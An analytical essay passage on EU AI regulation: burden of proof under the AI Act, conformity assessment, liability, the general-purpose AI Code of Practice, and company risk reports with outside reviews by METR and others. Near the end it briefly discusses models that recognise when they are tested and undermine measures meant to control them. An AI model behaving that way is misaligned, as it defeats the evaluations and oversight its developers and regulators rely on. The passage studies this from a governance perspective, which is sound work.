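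Article 9 and inability arguments also start from different places. Article 9 begins with the system's intended purpose and adds reasonably foreseeable misuse, while a strict inability argument begins with everything the model can do. The Act's approach has an advantage for a tool with one job, because the intended purpose limits what the provider has to assess. Buhl and colleagues warn that nobody can assess every possible use of a general-purpose system, and they suggest that developers may have to write safety cases for specific applications instead. But the provider of a CV-scoring tool may never look for abilities unrelated to scoring CVs, and so may overlook a danger that arises when someone gives the tool new data or connections.

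Article 9 does not require a provider to state which of these arguments it relies on or what would defeat that argument. Buhl and colleagues say a safety case should specify how long it is valid and which changes to the system or its use require a new version. Annex IV requires some related information, such as the system's limits and planned changes, but a provider can supply it without connecting it to the reasons for accepting a risk.

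Suppose the recruitment provider accepted the risk of religious discrimination because the model sorted only 51 percent of the CVs correctly in a test. A year later, the company that supplies the model replaces it with a better one, which would sort 70 percent correctly. The provider's own software has not changed, and the register still lists the risk as acceptable. If the provider had recorded that its judgement depended on the model failing the test, it would know to repeat the test before using the new model.

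## Who must convince whom

Suppose the recruitment provider repeats its test on the new model, and the model sorts 52 percent of the CVs correctly. This result is at the edge of the margin of error, so the model may have a slight ability to recognise religion, or the result may be due to chance. Who has to convince whom then determines whether the tool can stay on sale.

Discussions of AI safety usually call this the burden of proof, a phrase that treats three questions as one: who has to produce reasons, who judges them, and what happens if the judge is not persuaded. In a driving test, the learner has to show an examiner that she can drive, and she gets no licence if the examiner is in doubt. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to produce the evidence, and the court acquits the accused if it has doubts.

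### What doubtful evidence does

The emergency-call software shows how much the treatment of doubt matters. Suppose the law allowed it to miss at most 0.1 percent of cardiac arrests, and someone tested it on 3,000 calls about genuine arrests. If it missed none, the tester could be 95 percent confident that it was within the limit. Similar confidence that it exceeded the limit would require at least 7 misses, because software exactly at the limit would miss 3 calls on average and 7 or more only about 3 percent of the time. With 1 to 6 misses, the test would not establish either conclusion with that confidence.

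The table gives the chance that the software ends up on the market under each rule, for a good product and a bad one:

| True miss rate | The provider must show that it is within the limit | An authority must show that it exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 percent (half the limit) | 22 percent | 99.9 percent |
| 0.2 percent (twice the limit) | 0.2 percent | 61 percent |

If the provider bears the burden of proof, almost no bad software gets through, but most of the good software has to wait for more evidence. If the authority bears it, nearly all the good software stays on sale, and so does most of the bad. The rule also affects how much evidence there will be, because a provider that loses when the result is unclear has a reason to pay for a larger test, while one that wins has a reason to stop at 3,000 calls or fewer.

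### Regimes in which a regulator must agree first

A safety case normally starts from the assumption that a system is unsafe unless its developer argues convincingly that it is safe. Buhl and colleagues list nuclear power, onshore and offshore petrochemical plants, and railways as industries in which a regulator must approve the operator's safety case before granting a licence to build or operate. (Britain replaced its rail safety cases with safety certificates in 2006.) In nuclear power, the regulator often comments on early drafts, so an operator can learn about objections before construction.

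The licensing law sets this default, not the document. Buhl and colleagues also describe a regulator that collects safety cases only to learn from them and has no power to block a release. Another regulator they describe reads safety cases after an accident to decide whether the developer was negligent. In neither arrangement would a weak safety case keep a system off the market. Conversely, a law could require approval of an ordinary technical file before a system can be sold.

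Several EU laws already require something close to a safety case, usually under another name:

- **Offshore oil and gas.** Directive 2013/30/EU, adopted after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, requires a "report on major hazards" for each installation. The operator has to demonstrate that it has identified the major hazards and that its measures reduce the risk of a major accident to an acceptable level. It may not start until the authority has accepted the report.
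- **Nuclear power.** Under the 2014 amendment to the EU's nuclear safety directive, anyone who applies for a licence must submit a demonstration of nuclear safety.
- **Chemical plants.** The Seveso III Directive requires a safety report from sites with large amounts of dangerous substances. The authority must forbid operation if the safety measures are seriously deficient. This is weaker than a duty to obtain consent, since a plant about which the authority merely has doubts may be able to open.
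- **Railways.** Regulation (EU) No 402/2013 requires a risk assessment for significant changes to the railway system, which an independent body reviews.
- **Automated vehicles.** Under Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, the manufacturer of a fully automated vehicle has to document its safety concept and satisfy an approval authority that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk.

The rail rules are an example of an argued case and a rulebook working together. A railway company can show that a risk is acceptable by following recognised guidelines, comparing the system with a similar one, or estimating the risk directly. It can therefore rely on a code of practice where one fits and otherwise make its own argument. Buhl and colleagues model their list of arguments for AI on these three methods.

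EU law keeps the two approaches apart for vehicles. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that AI safety components in vehicles need no conformity assessment under the Act, because vehicles are in a section of Annex I that leaves such matters to the sector's own laws. A self-driving car may therefore need an outside authority to approve its safety concept, while the provider of software that helps dispatch ambulances assesses its own product.

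### The provider's duty to demonstrate

Under Article 16, in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, a provider must ensure that its high-risk system meets the requirements, and must demonstrate this when a national authority makes a reasoned request. Under Article 21, the provider must give the authority all the information and documentation needed to demonstrate this, in a language the authority can easily understand, along with any logs the provider controls. The provider issues the declaration of conformity under its "sole responsibility" and must keep the file available for ten years after the system goes on the market.

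The duty to produce reasons therefore lies with the provider from the start. Who judges them, and who loses if they are inconclusive, changes from stage to stage:

| Stage | Who judges | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Internal control (Annex VI) | The provider | The provider should not sign the declaration, but no outsider checks before sale |
| Assessment by a notified body (Annex VII) | The notified body | The provider gets no certificate and cannot sell |
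| Doubts in the supply chain | The distributor or deployer | Sale or use stops if there is reason to suspect a problem |
| Market surveillance (Article 79) | A national authority | The system probably stays on the market |
| Claim for damages | A court | The injured person loses, unless a legal presumption helps |

### Before sale: internal control and notified bodies

Article 43 requires internal control for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. Under the procedure in Annex VI, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements, and verifies that its development process and post-market monitoring match that documentation.

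A provider cannot honestly sign the declaration without knowing that its system complies, but the provider itself judges whether it knows this. If the emergency-call software missed 3 of 3,000 calls, its provider could report a miss rate of 0.1 percent, call that within the limit and start selling. A notified body might object that the true rate could be more than twice as high, but none sees the file. Callers and patients then bear the risk that the provider is wrong.

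Providers of biometric systems, the remaining area, may choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or, where available, common specifications (technical rules the Commission can adopt when standards are missing or inadequate). Otherwise they must follow the stricter procedure in Annex VII, which requires assessment by a notified body. The standards on Articles 9 to 15 are still unfinished, so every provider of a high-risk biometric system would need a notified body if the requirements applied today.

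Annex VII gives the notified body increasingly intrusive powers:

1. It examines the technical documentation and, where relevant, gets full access to the training, validation and testing data.
2. It may require the provider to supply more evidence or run more tests.
3. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
4. If all other reasonable means have failed, it can make a reasoned request for access to the trained model, including its parameters.

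The notified body issues a certificate if the system conforms and refuses one, with detailed reasons, if it does not. Annex VII does not specify what the body should do if it cannot tell. But the provider cannot sell without the certificate, and the body can keep asking for evidence, so the system stays off the market while the body is in doubt. This is the closest procedure in the Act to the licensing of an offshore platform. The certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III system, and the provider can appeal a refusal.

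Assessment by a notified body still differs from licensing in two ways. The notified body certifies that the system meets the Act's requirements, whereas the offshore authority accepts a demonstration about the risk of a major accident. The provider also chooses its own notified body. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, note that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies hired by the providers they assess.

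The Act makes it harder for a provider to shop around for a lenient assessor. A notified body must be independent of the provider and may not sell it consultancy services. The provider must declare that it has not lodged the same application elsewhere, and notified bodies must tell one another about certificates they refuse. A body that becomes known for refusing certificates may still lose customers. A public authority takes the notified body's place when the police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system.

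For AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, the provider follows the assessment procedure of the product law, and the notified body also has the Annex VII powers over data, tests and models. If the product law lets manufacturers avoid outside assessment by following standards, they may do so only if they have also applied standards or common specifications for all the AI requirements. Jacobs and colleagues question whether procedures designed for other products are suitable for assessing AI.

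### After sale: doubt and the market surveillance authority

Once a system is on the market, what a party must do about a suspected problem depends on its role. A distributor with reason to consider that a system does not conform may not sell it. A deployer with reason to consider that normal use may present a risk must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority. A dispatch centre that found its software missing calls from people with a strong accent therefore could not wait for proof before suspending use. A provider with reason to consider its system non-compliant must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. These duties encourage caution, but they help only if somebody notices the problem.

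The authority has more to establish. Under Article 79, it needs "sufficient reason" to consider that a system presents a risk. The EU's general market surveillance rules define such a risk as a danger beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended use. The authority then evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority must require the provider or another responsible company to fix, withdraw or recall it, normally within at most 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority restricts or bans the system in its own country. Other national authorities then have three months to object.

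The authority can demand full access to the provider's documentation and data sets to reach a finding. It gets the source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and other checks have proved insufficient. If the developer of an underlying general-purpose model withholds information that the authority needs to finish, the Commission's AI Office can obtain it and must pass on what is relevant within 30 days. With some exceptions, the AI Office itself supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

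On a plain reading, the authority has to find a breach, so a system stays on sale if the evidence is inconclusive. The same holds under Article 82, where the authority has to find that a compliant system presents a risk.

Article 79 could also be read more strictly. It covers breaches of the Act's "requirements and obligations", and one of those obligations is to demonstrate conformity on request. The authority could ask the provider to show that the emergency-call software stays within the limit. If the provider had only a test with 4 misses, the authority could treat the failed demonstration as the breach, without proving that the software misses too many calls. The provider would then lose in case of doubt, as it would before a notified body.

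This reading fits the wording of Article 16, but a provider would probably object that it turns every request for documents into a new approval procedure. The authority still needs a reason to request documents and to open an evaluation, so it could not use this route against every product on the market. No court has had to choose between the two readings, because the high-risk requirements do not apply yet. A written argument would be especially useful under the stricter reading, because the provider would have to explain quickly why its evidence is enough.

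### How the presumption of conformity shifts the burden

Under Article 40, a provider that has followed a listed harmonised standard does not have to explain why its solution meets the requirements the standard covers. An authority that disagrees must show that the provider did not follow the standard, that the problem lies outside the standard's scope, or that the standard is inadequate.

Suppose a standard allowed a credit-scoring tool's predicted and actual default rates to differ by up to 3 percentage points. An authority that preferred a limit of 1 point could not simply reject a tool with a gap of 2. The Act allows the authority to act against a system because of shortcomings in a standard, but it must identify them when it notifies the Commission. If another authority or the Commission challenges the measure and the Commission upholds it, a separate procedure on the standard follows.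 The dispute is then about a standard that hundreds of providers may be using, and the provider that followed it has little more to explain.

The Act states the burden more explicitly for common specifications. A provider that departs from them must "duly justify" that its own solution is at least equivalent, which is in effect a duty to argue.

Article 42 contains a narrower presumption that a system meets the requirement to take into account the setting in which people will use it if its training and test data reflect that setting. The provider still has to show that the data do reflect it. In the emergency-call example, the test included too few callers with a strong accent, so an authority could dispute whether the presumption applied.

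### Claims for damages

If a faulty product injures someone, the injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The revised Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 keeps this rule but makes it easier to meet. It counts software as a product and covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026.

Under Article 10 of the directive, a court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to protect against the kind of damage she suffered. It must also presume one if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these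 presumptions.

Suppose the emergency-call software misses a cardiac arrest because the caller has a strong accent, and the patient survives with brain damage. If the patient's lawyer shows that the provider's test data were not representative enough for Article 10 of the AI Act, the court would probably presume a defect, and the provider would have to prove there was none. A register row that reads "dispatcher reviews" would hardly persuade the court, but a tested argument about accents and dispatchers might. The patient would still have to deal with causation, for instance if the provider argued that a faster ambulance would have made no difference.

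Lawyers may therefore give providers conflicting advice. A written argument helps to rebut a presumption, but it also lists the objections the provider knew about, and a court can order its disclosure. Fear of litigation could lead AI providers to leave these objections out of the file, much as the strict test for medical devices encouraged companies to leave out their cost calculations. A provider that never looked for weaknesses may still do badly in court, since that failure could breach the AI Act.

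The presumption about safety requirements works in only one direction, because the directive does not presume that a product that complies with the AI Act is free of defects. The directive compensates for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for every harm a high-risk system can cause. A job applicant unfairly rejected by a recruitment tool, for example, would usually have to rely on discrimination law. Claimants also cannot point to a breach of the high-risk requirements until those requirements start to apply.

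### Specific rules or argued cases

Regulators can tell companies exactly what to do, or let them choose their methods and make them argue that they have done enough. Buhl and colleagues compare the two strategies and find that neither is better in general.

Safety cases are more flexible than prescriptive rules. Rules for a fast-moving technology may be outdated soon after a regulator adopts them, and they give developers little reason to invent better safety measures than the required ones. A safety case lets the developer, who usually knows most about the system, choose the measures.

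Rules are public and fairly short, so outsiders can check whether a regulator enforces them. They lead to more consistent decisions, and companies know in advance what they have to do, which usually makes compliance cheaper. A safety case may be long, technical and partly confidential, and whether it is accepted depends on the reviewer's judgement.

Neither strategy is clearly better at preventing gaming or regulatory capture. A company can exploit a loophole in a rule or get a weak argument past a reviewer. Industry can lobby the people who write rules, and a reviewer who relies on companies for expertise may come to see their products as they do. The regulator does most of its work on rules when writing them, and most of its work on safety cases when reviewing them.

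The AI Act combines features of both. It sets broad requirements, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so until the standards are available, providers have to choose methods and thresholds much as the writer of a safety case would. But in most areas of Annex III, no outside reviewer judges those choices before sale, whereas a safety case is supposed to receive independent scrutiny.

Buhl and colleagues also list conditions that favour safety cases, and they think most of them hold for frontier AI. The ordinary high-risk systems that the Act covers are different:

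| Condition that favours safety cases | Frontier AI (Buhl and colleagues) | High-risk systems under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Experts cannot specify adequate rules | Likely | Varies: less so for credit scoring, more so for new uses |
| Developers know far more than regulators | Likely | Often, though some providers know little about the model they build on |
| The risk is high | Possible | Serious for the people affected, but rarely catastrophic |
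| There are few developers | Likely for now | No |
| Developers can afford the cost | Likely | Many small firms cannot |

The last column is a rough judgement, but the number and size of providers clearly count against requiring a full safety case from all of them. This objection is much weaker if only a few kinds of new or especially dangerous system need one. Buhl and colleagues suggest a similar mix, in which regulators write specific rules for risks they understand and use safety cases at the frontier to learn which practices should become rules. The Act's procedure for biometrics already resembles this, since a provider needs an outside assessor until it can follow a standard.

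### Who will read the files

The Commission may extend the Annex VII procedure to other areas of Annex III, but it must first consider how well internal control prevents risks and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Capacity could decide the matter, as some invented figures illustrate. If a proper review takes one expert three weeks, a notified body with ten experts who each work 45 weeks a year can review 150 files a year. Europe would need 40 such bodies to review 6,000 files a year.

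It is unclear how many reviewers were in place at the end of 2026. Each member state needs an authority that designates notified bodies and one that supervises the market. The market supervisor also serves as the single point of contact. Shadow AI Watch (2026), citing the European Parliament's research service, reported in March that the Commission's list had single points of contact for only eight of the 27 member states, seven months after the deadline. The list may lag behind actual appointments, and more states have probably appointed theirs since. The Future of Life Institute (2026) adds that the authorities take very different forms. Cyprus, for example, chose a centralised model.

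Notified bodies depend on member states to appoint the authorities that designate them, and Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* described some states as late in appointing those authorities for medical devices with AI. Under *Annex XIV*, which the Digital Omnibus added to the Act, a body may assess only the types of AI system for which it holds a designation, so Europe could have dozens of notified bodies and still lack one for a particular biometric technique. Bodies that already assess regulated products have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the Act, about six months before the requirements for AI in those products take effect.

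The postponement gives governments more time to hire and train people. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticizes Brussels for only gaining time, although she objects mainly to the demands on companies.

A shortage of reviewers would be worse for safety cases than for checklists, because judging an argument takes more expertise. Buhl and colleagues warn that using safety cases may be inadvisable unless regulators build up the capacity to review them, among other things, since people could rely too heavily on unsound conclusions. Where a regulator must agree before a product is sold, a shortage would delay good products or let bad arguments pass after a quick look. Under internal control, it would not delay products, but people outside the provider might not read the argument until after someone has been hurt.

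## Model Reports under the EU Code of Practice

A shortage of reviewers matters less for the most capable AI models, because few companies make them. Article 9 and Annex IV govern high-risk systems, such as a tool that ranks job applicants. If such a tool runs on a general-purpose model, separate rules cover the model, and the strictest apply to models "with systemic risk". These models are at least as capable as the most advanced ones and could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

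Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. It does not specify what a good risk assessment looks like. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, sets this out (the Future of Life Institute hosts an online copy of the official text). The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to comply, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years.

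### From risk tiers to a decision

A company that signs the chapter first writes a framework, its standing policy for managing systemic risk (Commitment 1). In it, the company must describe and justify its criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and forecast when its models will reach the next level of danger.

For each model, the company then identifies the risks (Commitment 2). Four are always included: loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company must also look for others and write scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm. Next, it analyses the risks by testing the model and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be (Commitment 3). The estimate may be as simple as "unlikely" times "high", much like a row in the Spanish agency's risk register.

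Under Commitment 4, the company decides whether the risks are acceptable and may go ahead only if they are. For the four listed risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also justify how its use of the tiers ensures that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. Staying below a tier is therefore not enough by itself, which is what Buhl and colleagues would want. Article 9 does not require such a justification.

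The decision must also include a safety margin that allows for later improvements in the model, tests that failed to bring out its full ability, and safeguards that somebody might get around.

Suppose a company sets its cyber tier at solving 30 percent of a type of security exercise, and its new model solves 22 percent of a sample of 200. (All figures in this example are invented.) The model might still reach the tier. The margin of error on 200 exercises is 5.7 points, and the company's earlier models gained up to 5 points after release as users found better ways to prompt them. Together these could raise the score to 32.7 percent. If the company had tested 800 exercises with the same result, the margin of error would be 2.9 points and the total 29.9 percent, just below the tier.

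Adding the two allowances in full is cautious, because a company is unlikely to need both at once. The chapter requires only that the margin be "appropriate", so the company could instead count only one and stop at 200 exercises. It would have to give details of the margin in its Model Report, where a reader could see that it had left one out.

### Reasons for proceeding

The Model Report is the document that the company sends to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Measure 7.2, under the heading "Reasons for proceeding", requires three things:

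1. a detailed justification for why the systemic risks are acceptable, with the safety margins;
2. the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this justification "would no longer hold";
3. an account of how the company decided to proceed, including whether governments, outside evaluators or others influenced the decision.

In the example, the justification would be that the model scores below 30 percent even with the safety margin, and that a model scoring below 30 percent gives attackers too little help to matter. The justification would fail if, for example, a new tool or prompting method raised the score to 30 percent. The recruitment provider whose supplier replaced the underlying model had no such record.

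Under Measure 7.6, if one of these conditions occurs after release, the company has to update the report within a reasonable time. A serious incident, a material change in how people use the model, or a better method of testing can also require an update. If the company itself plans to add the new tool, it has to repeat the whole assessment before the tool goes on the market. Even without such a trigger, it must normally update the report on its most capable models every six months.

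The rest of the report supplies the background and the evidence. Measure 7.1 covers the model's design, versions and expected use, and the principles it should follow. Measure 7.3 requires all the test results that help explain the risks, how the company obtained and scored them, and the limits of the safeguards. It also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can judge for itself what a score means. Five samples would reveal a test that was broken throughout but would usually miss a fault that affects one answer in 50, though the AI Office can ask for more.

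### The Model Report beside a safety case and Annex IV

| Part of a safety case | Model Report | Annex IV |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and context | Versions, expected use and intended behaviour (7.1) | Points 1 and 3 |
| Top-level claim | The systemic risks are acceptable (7.2) | The system conforms (point 8); residual risk is acceptable, if point 5 includes that judgement |
| Justification | Detailed, for each risk and overall (7.2 and 4.1) | Reasons for single choices, such as design and metrics |
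| Evidence | Test results, methods and random samples (7.3) | Signed test reports (point 2) |
| Assumptions | About how people will use the model and build it into systems (7.3) | Some, under point 2 |
| Defeaters | Conditions under which the justification would fail (7.2), limits of the safeguards (7.3) | Foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk (point 3) |
| Confidence | Safety margins and stated uncertainties, but no overall level | None |
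| Outside scrutiny | Available reports from outside evaluators (7.4) | A notified body, for some systems |

Measure 7.2, which has no equivalent in Annex IV, comes close to meeting the definition of a safety case. It requires a claim about risk, reasons for that claim, and the conditions under which the claim would no longer hold.

The chapter does not require the company to break its justification into claims that a reader can examine one by one, so the weakest step could be hard to find in ten pages of prose. The conditions in Measure 7.2 are also narrower than defeaters, because "would no longer hold" implies that the justification holds today. The blocked camera on the robot arm was a flaw in the argument from the beginning, so a list of future changes would not have revealed it. Safety margins cover some present doubts, such as weak testing, but a margin on a measured score does not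 help if the company is measuring the wrong thing.

The Code also waives outside evaluation for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company has to show that it foresees no materially different way for harm to occur and that the new model scores no higher on relevant tests, apart from minor differences. This comparative argument is reasonable if somebody has assessed the reference model properly. However, a model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as the reference as long as the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The argument may then rest on a model that never had a Model Report.

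Nobody outside the company has to approve the report before the model is released. The company must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, unredacted except where national security law requires otherwise. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late. In that case, it must first send an interim version with its reasons for proceeding and any important changes in the wider risk landscape, but not the test results. The public may therefore be using the model for up to three weeks before the AI Office receives those results.

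The public gets a summary of the report only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The chapter does not give companies that build on the model a right to see the full report. Access to it would have helped the recruitment providers in the study by Punzi and colleagues.

### The legal effect of following the Code

Under Article 55, a provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate that it meets its duties until a harmonised standard exists. A provider that follows neither the Code nor a standard has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Some descriptions of the Code go further than Article 55. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) says that providers can demonstrate compliance "by signing" the Code. However, a signature alone proves little if the company then ignores its commitments.

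Following the Code does not give a presumption of conformity. European Parliament Research notes that the Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but that only harmonised standards provide the presumption. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards on general-purpose models, so no provider could have the presumption.

The Code puts the burden of justification on the company, whereas a standard would put the burden of objecting on the Commission. If a standard set the cyber tier at 30 percent, the Commission would have to find fault with the standard or with how the company followed it. Under the Code, the company chooses the tier and has to justify it, and the Commission can reject the justification without finding anything wrong with the Code. Signing still helps in practice, because the company knows what the AI Office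 expects to read.

By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Article 55 still applies to Meta's models, and the company has to find its own way to show compliance.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but enforcement began only a year later. The Commission can now fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and must consider commitments under the Code when it sets the amount. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers are too new for anyone to know how weak a justification would have to be before the Commission used them.

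### How companies' frameworks score

Full Model Reports need not be public, so outsiders mostly have to judge developers by what those developers choose to publish. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI examined the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. These resemble the frameworks in Commitment 1, although a company may have given the AI Office a more detailed one.

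The researchers scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They recorded a supporting quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere last with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve:

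| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Companies could therefore triple the median score by copying one another. The score they could reach this way is lowest for analysing and evaluating risks, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable. Measure 7.2 requires companies to justify that decision, but every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for unidentified risks, and many wrote that they "may consider" a step as important as pausing development.

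The scores record whether a commitment appears in a document, not how safe a company is, and a company might do more or less than it has promised. Scoring also involves judgement, and the standard came from an earlier paper by Siméon Campos, one of the co-authors. Companies have since revised their frameworks. The specific gaps are more informative than the percentages because anyone can check, for example, whether a framework defines "acceptable".

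### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Some developers now publish their reasoning as well as their policy. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. It is not a Model Report, but it lets outsiders see how a leading company reasons about these risks.

The misalignment section consists of eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims, followed by a list of limitations. Claim 1 is an inability argument, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Claim 5 is closer to a control argument, that safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from certain kinds of misalignment. Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient, which addresses completeness, something Annex IV leaves out. This format is much closer to a safety case than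 to the risk reports Greenblatt proposed, whose writers would not have to reach a favourable conclusion.

The numbering makes the argument easier to question. Claim 3 is that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". Its four sub-claims draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the actual training process and an assessment of the models, but each supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support the stronger conclusion if they are independent.

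In an invented example, a reader starts with even odds that a model is misaligned, and each line of evidence divides those odds by three. Four independent lines bring them to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2 percent. If all four share a blind spot and so count as one, the odds are 1 to 3, or 25 percent. Models that recognise when they are being tested could create such a blind spot, and Anthropic lists this among the limitations.

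In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he was once sceptical of these reports but now values them because they reveal alarming information that the company did not have to disclose. His view assumes that Anthropic has not quietly left out the most alarming information, which readers cannot check from the published report.

### What outside reviewers found

Anthropic has let METR, the non-profit that criticised its employee survey, review several of its reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (spring 2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly. METR was more critical of the February report on automated research, partly because Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research long before it could do all of that research.

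That possibility became the main issue in the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly described AI as significantly speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read a private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

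The public wording was defensible as a summary of Anthropic's best guess, but it hid how close the guess was to 2. For a company with a limit of 2, an estimate of 1.97 would leave a margin of 1.5 percent, far smaller than the uncertainty in such an estimate. Under the Code, that company would have to explain why such a small safety margin was appropriate.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) concludes, as Anthropic had, that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But it finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

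On the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. AP (2026) reported the estimate without that restriction, saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

Readers cannot check much of this. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could also disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence. It reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator with the same access might have reached a different estimate.

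### Outside assessors inside the companies

The terms for outside reviewers changed during the autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older arrangement. They based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could redact or veto what they wrote. It did neither, but because it had a veto, readers can't rule out that it blocked other reviews.

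Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports but can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. It is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with several other organisations.

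OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with an agreed scope. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the measures meant to control them or their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

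OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI accepted them voluntarily.

Both companies choose their own assessors and set the terms, and a critical report does not stop a release. The Code also lets the company choose its evaluators, but it requires outside tests before release unless the model is similarly safe to another model or the company cannot find anyone qualified. The evaluators must be financially and operationally independent. When outside evaluators study a model after release, the company's disclosure rules normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days.

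The Code also lets the AI Office see more than METR's readers can. It treats AI that autonomously improves AI as a loss-of-control risk. If a company relied on an estimate like 1.97 to justify releasing a model in the EU, it would have to give the AI Office that figure, even if it withheld the figure from the public.
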